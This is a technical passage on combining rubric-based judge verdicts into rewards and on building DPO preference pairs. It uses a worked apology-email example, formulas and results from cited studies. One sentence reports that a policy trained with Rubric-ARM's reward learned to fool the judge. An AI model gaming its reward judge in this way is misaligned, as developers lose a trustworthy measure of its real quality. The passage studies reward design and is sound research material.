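The first three criteria are hard rules, even though the third needs a judge that reads the email. The third also isn't strictly atomic, since it combines taking responsibility with not blaming the courier. In practice the two usually go together, because an email that blames the courier has hardly taken responsibility. The third criterion's weight is debatable. The prompt outright forbids blaming the courier, so a stricter developer might choose 1.0. Warmth is a principle. The prompt never mentions it, but a customer would expect it in an apology.

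## Turning the judge's verdicts into a reward

The judge checks an email against four criteria and gives four verdicts, but training needs a single number or a single preference. Two rules for combining the verdicts can rank the same emails differently, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### The weighted sum

The simplest rule adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total weight:

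$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and the verdict $v_k$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation.

Suppose the policy writes four apology emails, and the judge checks them against the rubric above, with weights of 1.0 for length, 1.0 for the discount, 0.7 for not blaming the courier and 0.3 for warmth.

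| Draft | Under 100 words | Offers 10% | Doesn't blame courier | Warm | Weighted score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean draft | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Courier draft | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.767 | 0.75 |
| Long draft | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| Cold draft | yes | no | yes | no | 0.567 | 0.50 |

The weights add up to 3.0. The courier draft loses 0.7 of that, which leaves 2.3 out of 3.0, or 0.767.

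With equal weights, the courier draft and the long draft tie at 0.75, so DPO can't pair them. Because the group average is also 0.75, GRPO gives both an advantage of zero. The policy learns nothing from either draft, although each has a fault.

A tie is harmless when two answers are equally good, but yes/no verdicts allow so few scores that answers of different quality can also tie. Four equally weighted criteria give sixteen combinations of verdicts but only five scores. The unequal weights above give ten scores, so some ties remain. For example, a cold email that blames the courier loses 0.7 and 0.3, as much as the long draft loses for its length. Weights that depend only on the type of criterion help even less. Jiang and colleagues give every hard rule a weight of 3 and every principle a weight of 1, which would make the courier draft and the long draft tie again at 0.70.

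The main attraction of the weighted sum is that a developer can trace every score back to a verdict and change a weight that seems wrong. But someone has to choose the weights. Gunjal and colleagues had their rubric generator propose a number for each criterion, then replaced these with one fixed number per label, including 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. They found such sums easier to control but sometimes brittle. A sum also lets an answer make up for a serious failure by meeting enough minor criteria. In a rubric with ten equal criteria, an answer that left out the discount would lose only a tenth of the reward.

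The verdicts can be numeric scores instead of yes or no. In RLCF, the method from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 100. A single score is noisy, so RLCF averages 25 sampled scores per criterion, which also makes exact ties rare. With fewer samples, training worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

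Gunjal and colleagues divide each score by the total weight so that rewards are comparable between prompts with different rubrics. The original GRPO doesn't need this division because its advantages don't depend on the scale of the scores. The division matters when a developer compares score gaps from different prompts, for example to decide which DPO pairs to keep. Liu and Wang use normalised scores for DPO and raw scores for GRPO.

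### One overall score from a judge that sees the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues also tried handing the whole rubric to the judge and asking for one rating:

$$r(x,y) = \mathrm{rescale}\big(J(x,\, y,\, c_1, \dots, c_K)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the judge's rating from 1 to 10, $c_1, \dots, c_K$ are the criteria with their importance labels, and "rescale" maps the rating to a number between 0 and 1. They call this implicit aggregation.

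Nobody has to set numerical weights, and the judge can consider how badly a response misses a criterion. It can treat an email of 101 words as a small lapse and one of 300 words as a large one, whereas a yes/no verdict on length would treat them the same. This version did best overall in Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science tests, and it produced the scores for model-written and physicians' rubrics in the first HealthBench table above.

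The drawback is that the log now contains a 7 with no explanation. That was one of the complaints about overall scores, although a judge with the rubric at least has the right things to look for. Ties can also be common, since there are only ten possible ratings. Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice to the developer, which seems right, because someone who has to explain or debug the reward may reasonably prefer the sum even if it trains a slightly worse model.

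### All or nothing

A much stricter rule gives credit only to an answer that meets every criterion:

$$r(x,y) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark of 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by human experts. A judge model checks each criterion separately, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5, the best model tested, passed 77.9% of the time.

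The rule makes sense when failing one requirement makes the answer useless. It needs no weights, and an answer gets no credit for meeting easy criteria if it fails a hard one. It also protects against undeserved credit. The cold draft fails two criteria, so the judge would have to be wrong about both for it to earn any.

As a training reward, though, it can leave the policy with very little to learn from. Prompts in AdvancedIF have between six and ten criteria on average, depending on the category. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy meets each of eight criteria 80% of the time, independently of the others. Only 17% of its answers would pass. In GRPO with groups of eight answers, about 23% of groups would contain no passing answer, so all their rewards would be zero. If the policy met each criterion only 60% of the time, that would happen in 87% of groups.

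An all-or-nothing reward also magnifies the judge's mistakes. With eight criteria, a judge that is right about each one 95% of the time would reject a perfect answer about a third of the time. Under an equally weighted sum, each mistake would remove only an eighth of the full reward.

For the four emails, the rule gives the clean draft 1 and the others 0. An email a few words over the limit gets the same score as one with no discount and no warmth. The rule also works poorly for principles, because someone has to decide how warm an email must be to pass.

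### Hard rules before principles

Liu and Wang's evaluator, ReVeR, compares answers on hard rules first and uses principles only to separate those that meet the same number of them:

$$S(x,y) = h + \frac{\bar{q}}{101}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hard rules the answer meets, and $\bar{q}$ is its average score on the principles, each of which the judge marks from 0 to 100. The divisor is 101 rather than 100 so that perfect scores on every principle add only 100/101, slightly less than one hard rule. An email that meets more hard rules therefore always scores higher than one that meets fewer, however warm the second email is.

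The email rubric has three hard rules and one principle, warmth. Suppose the judge gives the clean, courier, long and cold drafts warmth scores of 90, 60, 80 and 10. Their totals are 3.89, 2.59, 2.79 and 2.10. The long draft now ranks above the courier draft, reversing their order under the weighted sum. Both drafts break one hard rule, so their warmth scores decide the order. The formula gives every hard rule the same weight, so a developer can't make blaming the courier count as worse than running long, or the reverse.

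Liu and Wang tested how well the principles break ties. In their benchmarks, 41–42% of pairs tied on hard rules, and the better answer had the higher average on principles in 58–59% of those pairs, slightly better than guessing. On the instruction-following prompts of RubricBench, ReVeR (before its generator's reinforcement learning) picked the right answer in 75.8% of the pairs that hard rules decided and 43.4% of the pairs that principles decided, which is worse than guessing. These results support putting hard rules first. They also suggest that two answers can get different scores without good reason.

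### Using the judge's confidence

Jiang and colleagues deal with ties by looking at how sure the judge is. When their evaluator, Rubric-ARROW, gives its verdict on a criterion, the judge assigns a probability to the word "true" and another to the word "false". The score for the criterion is the difference:

$$d_k = p_k^{\mathrm{true}} - p_k^{\mathrm{false}}, \qquad r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, d_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

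A confident yes is close to 1, a confident no is close to −1, and a doubtful verdict is near 0.

Suppose the courier draft mentions that "our delivery partner has had a difficult week". The judge might give "true" a probability of 0.4 and "false" 0.6, for a difference of −0.2. It gives a higher probability that the long draft breaks the 100-word limit, with 0.02 for "true" and 0.98 for "false", a difference of −0.96. If every criterion that the drafts meet gets a difference of 0.96 and the weights are equal, the courier draft scores 0.67 and the long draft 0.48. This breaks the tie without requiring the judge to generate any more text.

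Jiang and colleagues compared this with yes/no scoring on pairs of answers from InFoBench and from IFBench, another test of instruction following. As a control, they replaced the judge's probabilities with random ones.

| | InFoBench, judge's probabilities | InFoBench, random | IFBench, judge's probabilities | IFBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties resolved correctly | 98 of 140 | 63 of 140 | 68 of 115 | 67 of 115 |
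| Correct verdicts kept | 305 of 312 | 160 of 312 | 234 of 255 | 130 of 255 |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 5 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 13 of 74 | 38 of 74 |

Yes/no scoring produced ties on 29% of the InFoBench pairs and 26% of the IFBench pairs. On InFoBench, scoring with the judge's probabilities resolved 70% of the ties correctly and made very few correct verdicts wrong.

The IFBench result is weaker than it looks, because random probabilities resolved almost as many ties there as the judge's probabilities did. Jiang and colleagues point out that the random probabilities also overturned about half of the correct verdicts, but that makes them an easy control to beat, since nobody would replace a clear verdict with a random number. A fairer comparison would keep the yes/no verdicts and break only the ties at random. By the counts in the table, that would get about 78% of the InFoBench pairs right,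 against 84% with the judge's probabilities, and about 70% of the IFBench pairs, against 71%.

It also gives a response credit for the judge's uncertainty, which doesn't measure quality. The courier draft above scores well partly because its blame of the courier is hard to detect. And the developer needs access to the judge's probabilities, which a commercial model may not provide.

### Judging one answer or comparing two

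All the rules so far give a pointwise reward, meaning that the judge scores an email without seeing any other. A pairwise judge reads two emails and picks one. Such judges often favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, so Xu and colleagues have Rubric-ARM judge each pair in both orders and average the results:

$$r(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ wins when shown first}\,] + \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ wins when shown second}\,]\Big)$$

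An answer that wins in both orders gets 1, and one that loses in both gets 0. If the verdict changes with the order, the answer gets 0.5. In GRPO, Xu and colleagues compare every rollout with the policy's greedy answer, which it writes by always choosing the most probable next token. For DPO, they keep a pair only if the verdict is the same in both orders.

Comparing answers can be easier than scoring them separately, because the judge doesn't need a consistent sense of what deserves a 0.7. Jiang and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-4.1-Mini writing the rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judging. Average accuracy was 71.3% for comparing and 42.1% for scoring. Guessing would be right about half the time on most pairs, so ties that counted as errors probably explain much of the lower figure. The gap was much smaller with Qwen3-8B in both roles, at 58.9% for comparing and 57.3% for scoring.

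Pairwise rewards also produce ties. They have only three possible values, so many rollouts in a group will share one, and if all of them beat the rival in both orders, GRPO gets no training signal from that group. A pairwise reward also depends on the rival, whereas a pointwise score stays the same whatever else is in the group. For example, a middling email gets 1 against a poor rival and 0 against a good one.

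Pairwise and pointwise rewards gave almost equal training results in one comparison. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on Rubric-ARM's pairwise rewards, and Jiang and colleagues trained the same model on Rubric-ARROW's pointwise ones. The average of the four IFEval scores was 81.0 with the pairwise reward and 80.7 with the pointwise one. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the averages were 50.5 and 50.1. But when Liu and Wang used Rubric-ARM's reward, their policy learned to fool the judge, and its average score then fell below its starting point.

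### Checking by program

Code is better than a language model at checking some criteria, such as length. A program can count the words in an email exactly, while a language model can easily misjudge whether there are 98 or 104.

In RLCF, a model writes a program for a criterion only when it is confident that code can check that criterion exactly. The program returns 0 or 100, and the developer averages that with the judge's score. Averaging reduces the effect of a judge's mistake but doesn't remove it. If the judge mistakenly gives a 130-word email 80 for length and the program gives it 0, the email still gets 40.

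One reason to keep the judge involved is that programs make mistakes too. One prompt in the paper asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. The program gave 100 to both a correct translation and an answer with a few words of Spanish followed by fragments of several other languages. The judge, using the checklist, gave the first answer 95.2 and the second 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each kind of checking removed. The figures are the percentage of FollowBench answers that met every constraint, first overall and then for two types of constraint.

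| Scoring | Overall | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Programs without the judge | 73.6 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Judge without programs | 73.8 | 68.7 | 55.2 |
| Judge and programs | 75.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Combining the judge with programs did best overall. The gain came from content constraints, which limit what an open-ended answer should discuss. On format constraints, where programs should help most, the judge did better without them. The result also didn't carry over to Qwen2.5-7B before instruction tuning, which after training met every constraint 51.7% of the time with programs and 55.3% without them. It's plausible that adding programs to a judge's score helps, but this experiment doesn't settle the question.

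ReVeR's judge makes the decision separately for each answer. It can write and run up to three short Python programs, and is instructed to base its verdict on their output when a criterion requires counting or matching text. Liu and Wang illustrate this with a prompt that asks for a college recommendation containing the letter p at least 15 times. One answer has 16 p's and the other has 13, and neither names a college.

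ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and preferred the answer with 16 in all six runs. That answer met three of the four hard rules and scored 10 on the one principle, for a total of 3.10. The other met two and scored 0, for a total of 2.00. Rubric-ARM's judge had the same rule about the letter p but had to check it by reading alone. In one order, it decided that only the answer with 13 met the rule. In the other, it decided that neither did, but that the answer with 13 came closer. It chose the wrong answer in both orders all three times. Judging in both orders only catches verdicts that depend on position, so it can't catch a consistent mistake like this one.

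Liu and Wang picked this case to show their method at its best. Across pairs built from IFEval, ReVeR's distilled version was right 81.4% of the time and Rubric-ARM 70.8%. Access to code doesn't explain the whole gap, because ReVeR's underlying 4-billion-parameter model, with the same tools but no training as an evaluator, was right only 70.7% of the time.

Programs that a model writes on the spot can also crash or run out of time. This happened in 17.2% of the judging runs that Liu and Wang collected from the larger teacher model, which had one attempt per run. The trained judge has three attempts, so it can repair a failed program. If it still lacks evidence that an answer meets a hard rule, it must count the rule as broken, so a good email could lose a full point because of a bug. RLCF avoids some of this variation by writing the program once for each criterion and using it on every answer.

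### How good the judge has to be

A rubric makes the judge's job easier, which should help small judges most. To test this, Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 medical answers that clinicians had approved and had o3 write a worse version of each. Judges of different sizes then scored both versions. The rubric helped every judge pick the approved answer, and the smallest judges improved the most.

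They then trained policies with GRPO using four different judges, with and without rubrics.

| Judge | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

With a rubric, the 7-billion-parameter judge went from clearly the worst to second best, and it trained a better policy than any judge did without one. This is encouraging for developers who can't afford a large judge, but the results didn't change steadily with judge size. The 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, and the smallest Qwen judge beat both larger ones. Differences of a point or so between these runs may be noise.

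Besides using a larger judge, a developer can train the judge or average several of its judgements. He et al. found that a model prompted to check criteria wasn't reliable enough for their training, so they fine-tuned a judge on verdicts from human annotators. ReVeR's 4-billion-parameter model averaged 57.0% on preference pairs before training and 68.1% after it, although Liu and Wang trained the rubric generator as well as the judge. Judging each answer five times and averaging the scores raised that to 73.5%, compared with 71.7% for a single judgement from the much larger teacher, but each extra judgement takes more compute.

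### What DPO and GRPO need from the score

The four drafts show how much it matters that DPO uses only the order of the scores, while GRPO also uses their spacing.

| Rule | Clean | Courier | Long | Cold | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.767 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.75 |
| Equal weights | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| All or nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
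| Hard rules first | 3.89 | 2.59 | 2.79 | 2.10 | 2.84 |

If a developer builds a DPO pair from the best and worst drafts, every rule except all-or-nothing pairs the clean draft with the cold one. All-or-nothing leaves three drafts tied for worst. The exact weights hardly matter here, but they matter more if the policy writes only two drafts for each prompt. If those are the courier draft and the long draft, the unequal weights rank the courier draft higher, the hard-rules-first score ranks the long draft higher, and the other two rules give no pair.

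GRPO uses all four scores, so it is more sensitive to details such as the weights. With the unequal weights, the courier draft scores 0.767 and the average is 0.75, so GRPO would make that draft slightly more likely, even though the prompt forbids blaming the courier. The weight of the criterion about blame is debatable. If the developer raised it from 0.7 to 1.0, the draft would score 0.697 while the average stayed at 0.75, and GRPO would make the draft less likely.

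A subtler problem with hard-rules-first scoring is that it guarantees the order of the emails but not the spacing between their scores. An email that meets all three hard rules with no warmth scores 3.00, and one that breaks a hard rule with perfect warmth scores 2.99. DPO would treat the first as better, as intended, but GRPO would treat the two as practically equal. A developer could fix this by giving the principles less weight, for example by dividing their part of the score by ten, which would not change the order of any emails.

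Most of the evidence about judges can't show whether their scores are well spaced. Liu and Wang, Jiang and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all report accuracy on preference pairs, which measures only how often a judge ranks the better answer higher. A judge could have perfect accuracy and still give GRPO badly spaced rewards.

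## Building preference pairs for DPO from rubric scores

DPO needs only the order of the scores, but a developer still has to decide which answers to pair. Four apology emails make six possible pairs, and each would teach the policy something different.

### From sampled answers to a trained policy

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the policy, with enough randomness that they differ.
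2. Score every answer with the same rubric.
3. Pair a higher-scoring answer (chosen) with a lower-scoring one (rejected).
4. Discard pairs whose order is doubtful or whose answers are too alike.
5. Train on the remaining pairs with DPO, using the policy from before training as the reference.

RLCF, Rubric-ARM, ReVeR and rDPO all follow these steps. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduced rDPO for models that answer questions about images. The four recipes differ mostly in how many answers they sample and which pairs they keep.

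| Recipe | Answers per prompt | Pairing | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCF | 2 | The two answers | The 40% that differ most on any one criterion |
| Rubric-ARM | 2 | The two answers | Those where the judge prefers the same answer in both orders |
| ReVeR | 8 | Best and worst | Those with a score gap above 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| rDPO | 32 | Up to four pairs with the largest gaps | Those with a minimum gap and a clear difference on essential criteria |

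Judging two answers takes little compute, but they are often both good or both bad. If half of the policy's emails are acceptable, two samples include at least one acceptable and one unacceptable email only half the time, while eight samples do so 99% of the time.

For ReVeR, Liu and Wang score each of the eight answers twice and average the results. The chosen answer must also be complete, so an email that breaks off halfway can't be chosen. They ended up with about 20,400 pairs. Their matching GRPO run used 21,627 prompts, so the filter probably removed few prompts.

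The 0.05 threshold is lenient. The email rubric has three hard rules and one principle, warmth. Under ReVeR's scoring, two emails that meet the same hard rules pass the filter as a pair if their warmth scores differ by just over 20 points out of 100. That difference is weak grounds for a preference, since scores on ReVeR's principles identified the better answer only slightly more often than chance.

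Yu and colleagues set stricter requirements for chosen and rejected answers. Their judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and they take the median of three runs. A chosen answer must get full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit. A rejected answer must fail an essential criterion or get partial credit on at least two. No answer can appear in more than two pairs.

The pairs these rules produce depend heavily on which criteria the rubric marks as essential. Suppose a developer applies the rules to the four emails, leaving aside the minimum gap, and marks only the word limit and the discount as essential. The courier draft meets both, so it can be a chosen answer but never a rejected one. The rules would choose it over the long draft and the cold draft, and both pairs would train the model to blame the courier more often. Marking the courier criterion as essential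 would prevent this.

### The four emails as DPO data

Using the weighted scores from the previous section, the clean draft scores 1.00, the courier draft 0.767, the long draft 0.667 and the cold draft 0.567. The developer takes the best draft (clean) as $y_w$ and the worst (cold) as $y_l$, a gap of 0.433, and drops the other two.

The loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.693, as it does for every pair. Suppose training raises the clean draft's log-ratio to +2 and lowers the cold draft's to −1. The policy is now about 7.4 times as likely to write the clean draft as the reference was, and 0.37 times as likely to write the cold one. With $\beta = 0.1$,

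$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times [2 - (-1)]\big) = -\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$$

The pair's weight in the next update also falls. This weight is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the number inside $\sigma$ in the loss, and $\sigma(-z)$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.43.

Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also differ by 3, so they give the same loss of 0.554, even though the clean draft has become less likely. To counter this, Liu and Wang add a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, as do Xu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues tried a similar term and found that it made most tasks worse, though it helped with counting. They instead use $\beta = 0.5$, which they say keeps the policy closer to the reference. At that setting, log-ratios of +2 and −1 would already reduce the loss to 0.20.

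Dropping the middle two emails removes useful comparisons, and the loss doesn't reveal this. The clean and cold drafts differ in the discount and the warmth, but both are under 100 words and neither blames the courier. The policy therefore learns little from this pair about length or blame. A developer could also pair the clean draft with the courier draft and with the long draft, but rDPO's limit of two uses per answer would allow only one of these extra pairs.

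### What the loss ignores and what filtering recovers

The DPO loss ignores the size of the rubric gap. Two emails scoring 0.80 and 0.75 on another prompt therefore start with the same loss and weight as the clean and cold drafts, although their gap is 0.05 rather than 0.433. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the starting weight of 0.5, and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that the rubric gap doesn't change it. If training changes both pairs' log-ratios by the same amounts, their losses stay equal.

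A small gap is also more likely to be in the wrong direction. Suppose the judge's score for an email varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. A true gap of 0.05 would then be reversed 24% of the time, and a gap of 0.433 almost never. Averaging two scores per answer, as Liu and Wang do, would reduce the 24% to 16%.

Filtering removes many of these unreliable pairs, but it recovers only a little of the information about how much better the preferred response scored. A pair that barely passes the threshold still counts as much as one with the largest possible gap.

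Large score gaps seem to help, although the evidence is mixed on how much. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on image generators, compared three ways of choosing among the six pairs that four images make. It reports that pairs with the largest gap produced the best model, pairs with the smallest gap produced the worst, and using all six pairs fell in between. Yu and colleagues ran a similar test but first removed every pair below a minimum gap. On their in-house benchmark, the largest gaps gave 61.01, random gaps 60.76 and the smallest gaps 59.96. So once near-ties are removed, choosing the largest gap may add little.

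A strict filter also discards useful data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the required score gap from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. It also increased the share of pairs whose chosen answer came from a stronger teacher model, so the filter changed which models wrote the answers as well as the score gap between them.

In RLCF, discarding 20% or 40% of the pairs gave similar results whether the researchers filtered by the overall score or by the largest difference on one criterion. When they discarded 90%, performance fell sharply on both benchmarks they checked. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* concludes that some harder pairs, with smaller differences, are worth keeping. Having fewer pairs could also explain part of the drop.

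Pairing the best answer to each prompt with the worst can make nearly every pair easy. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) did this with answers from models of very unequal ability, scoring each answer from 1 to 5. Of its 245,898 pairs, 86.5% had a chosen answer scoring at least 4.9, and 96.7% had a rejected answer scoring below 2. Requiring a minimum score gap would remove almost nothing from such data, and the policy would train on few pairs in which a good answer beats a decent one.

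A developer who trusts the sizes of the gaps can put them into the loss. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed subtracting an amount that grows with the difference in scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,] - \Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the offset. In the simplest version, $\alpha = 1$ and $\Delta$ is the gap itself. With log-ratios of +2 and −1, the loss is then 0.58 for the pair with a gap of 0.05 and 0.76 for the pair with a gap of 0.433, so training keeps pushing harder on the clean and cold drafts.

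Amini and colleagues report that DPO with an offset, which requires a larger margin for pairs with a larger score gap, beat ordinary DPO, especially when there were few pairs. With rubric rewards, the spacing of the scores would then matter, as it does in GRPO, and gaps would have to be comparable between prompts. Filtering is safer when a developer has tested only whether the judge ranks answers correctly.

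### RLCF's results

RLCF is the clearest test of rubric-built pairs because its researchers compared several sources of preferences on the same prompts. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, after removing conversations that were toxic, not in English, or longer than two turns. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each instruction, and the 72-billion-parameter judge scored them against a checklist based on other models' answers. Keeping 40% of the pairs would leave about 52,000, and two passes through them in batches of 1,024 would take only about a hundred updates.

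Grading took far longer than training. With 25 scores per criterion, grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, while DPO took about three hours. Using five scores per criterion cut the grading time to 40 hours.

The researchers compared RLCF with five other methods:

- *Distillation* fine-tunes the policy on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model, without preference pairs.
- *Skywork* and *ArmoRM* are trained reward models that choose the better answer in each pair.
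- *UltraFeedback* has the large judge rate answers on four fixed qualities, such as honesty.
- *AI judge* has the same judge give 25 overall scores from 0 to 100, without a checklist.

The table shows results on RLCF's five benchmarks. The FollowBench figure is the percentage of answers that meet every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

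| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Distillation | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| DPO, Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| DPO, ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| DPO, AI judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
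| DPO, RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

RLCF was the only method that improved on the starting model on all five benchmarks. The comparison with the AI judge is the most informative because both methods used the same large model to score answers. When that model scored answers without a checklist, training on the resulting preferences made the policy worse on every benchmark. RLCF also used programs to check some criteria, but they can't explain the whole difference, since RLCF reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them.

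Skywork did better than RLCF on both tests of general helpfulness. Its lead on AlpacaEval was 8.6 points, or 4.4 after adjusting for answer length. ArmoRM and UltraFeedback also beat RLCF on the length-adjusted version. But Skywork lowered the scores on IFEval and FollowBench, so a developer who cares mostly about following precise instructions has good reason to prefer RLCF's checklists. UltraFeedback's apparent gain on FollowBench may be an error, because the paper's scores for the five difficulty levels average 70.1, not the reported 72.6.

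The results were weaker when the researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction tuning.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 74.8 | 38.8 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
| Fine-tuning on WildChat answers | 43.1 | 79.5 | 55.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| DPO, RLCF | 46.2 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 19.4 | 11.2 |

RLCF still helped on four benchmarks, but ordinary fine-tuning did better on FollowBench, and Arena-Hard scores didn't improve. One plausible reason is that an untuned model rarely writes a good answer, so DPO may teach it to prefer the better of two poor samples, while fine-tuning shows it good answers.

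Skywork's mixed results are surprising because it predicts which answer people prefer much better than the checklists do. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, a test of reward models, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and the checklists 80.7%. On safety questions, Skywork was right 93.0% of the time and the checklists 71.4%. The researchers warn against using RLCF in place of safety training.

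DPO learns only from the pairs, so a rule that selects good answers may still build poor pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) tested this by training the same model on two sets of 4,000 pairs, using the same critic. One set was ranked with a hard gate on a requirement and the other by the sum of the scores. The success rate per sampled answer was 31.1% with the gate and 13.4% with the sum. On a set of school mathematics problems, where the format scores no longer varied much, the two rules built nearly identical pairs and the trained policies did equally well.

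### rDPO: correct answers can make poor pairs

Yu and colleagues tested rubric-based preference pairs on questions with an answer key. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on questions about diagrams (AI2D), charts (ChartQA) and multi-step reasoning problems (M3CoT). They built the pairs from outcomes in one version and from rubrics in the other. In both versions, the policy wrote 32 answers per question.

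| Pairs built from | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| Outcomes | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| Rubrics | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

Training on outcome pairs made the model worse on all three tests, even though the policy had written every answer itself. A model can misread a chart and still get the right number, and an outcome filter could then choose that answer over one with better reasoning. A rubric with criteria for the intermediate facts would catch the misreading.

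The size of the drop is puzzling, since outcome rewards often work well in mathematics. The rubrics also brought in outside knowledge. Stronger models wrote them, using trusted reference answers where those existed, and each criterion came with a reference fact. The comparison therefore supports the rubric pipeline as a whole, but doesn't show how much splitting a score into criteria helps by itself.

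In a larger experiment, Yu and colleagues trained the model to write concisely and tested it on their own benchmark. It scored 61.01 after several rounds of DPO and 59.27 after a single round. The original model scored 59.48, but 52.36 when prompted to be concise, so most of the gain from 52.36 to 61.01 made up for the harm done by the prompt.

The tests of individual rules suggest that the quality of each answer matters more than the size of the gap. The score fell to 58.36 without the requirements on essential criteria and to 59.34 without the limit on how often an answer could appear. Both drops are larger than the one from choosing pairs with the smallest gaps instead of the largest.

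### How wrong pairs arise and how to find them

Some pairs are wrong because the judge made a mistake. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the prompt requires exactly two paragraphs and the keyword "open-source". Rubric-RM's judge miscounted a correct answer as having three paragraphs and preferred one that left out the keyword. DPO on that pair would train the policy to ignore a requirement that the rubric states correctly.

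Other judging mistakes depend on the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter judge called RRM on pairs from IFEval, with the answers in a fixed order and then reversed. Its accuracy was 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other. Rubric-ARM's accuracy changed by 0.8 points on the same test. Dropping pairs whose verdict flips when the order is reversed removes this kind of error, and developers can use the share of flipped verdicts to decide how much to trust the judge.

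Sampling more answers per prompt can put more of the judge's random mistakes into the preference pairs. Suppose all the policy's emails are good, but the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. With two emails per prompt, the judge fails at least one on about 10% of prompts. With eight, that rises to 34%, and a rule that pairs the best and worst scores will usually pick a wrongly failed email as the rejected answer. The score gap will look large, so setting a minimum gap won't remove these pairs. Scoring the two selected emails again before training would catch most of them, as long as the mistakes are random.

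A pair can also be misordered even if every verdict is correct. RLCF filters pairs by the largest difference on a single criterion but orders the answers by their overall scores. If the policy writes only the courier draft and the long draft, their scores differ completely on length and on blame, so the pair would probably pass the filter. The courier draft has the higher total and becomes the chosen answer. A developer can find such pairs by listing every chosen answer that breaks a hard rule the rejected answer meets.

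Liu and Wang's teacher model ranked about 20% of its labelled pairs the opposite way to the human label, which gives a rough idea of how common reversed pairs are. Some of those labels may be wrong, and pairs with larger score gaps should be reversed less often. But a developer should still expect a fair number of reversed pairs, even from a strong judge.

Some pairs are in the right order but differ mainly in something the rubric doesn't cover, which is harder to notice. If the chosen emails are usually longer, DPO may teach the policy to write longer emails. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) guards against this by discarding pairs in which one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. It also requires a minimum score for the chosen answer, so that DPO doesn't train the policy to imitate the better of two bad answers. For prompts like the apology email, the length rule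 could remove useful pairs, such as a 90-word and a 150-word answer that would teach the policy the word limit.

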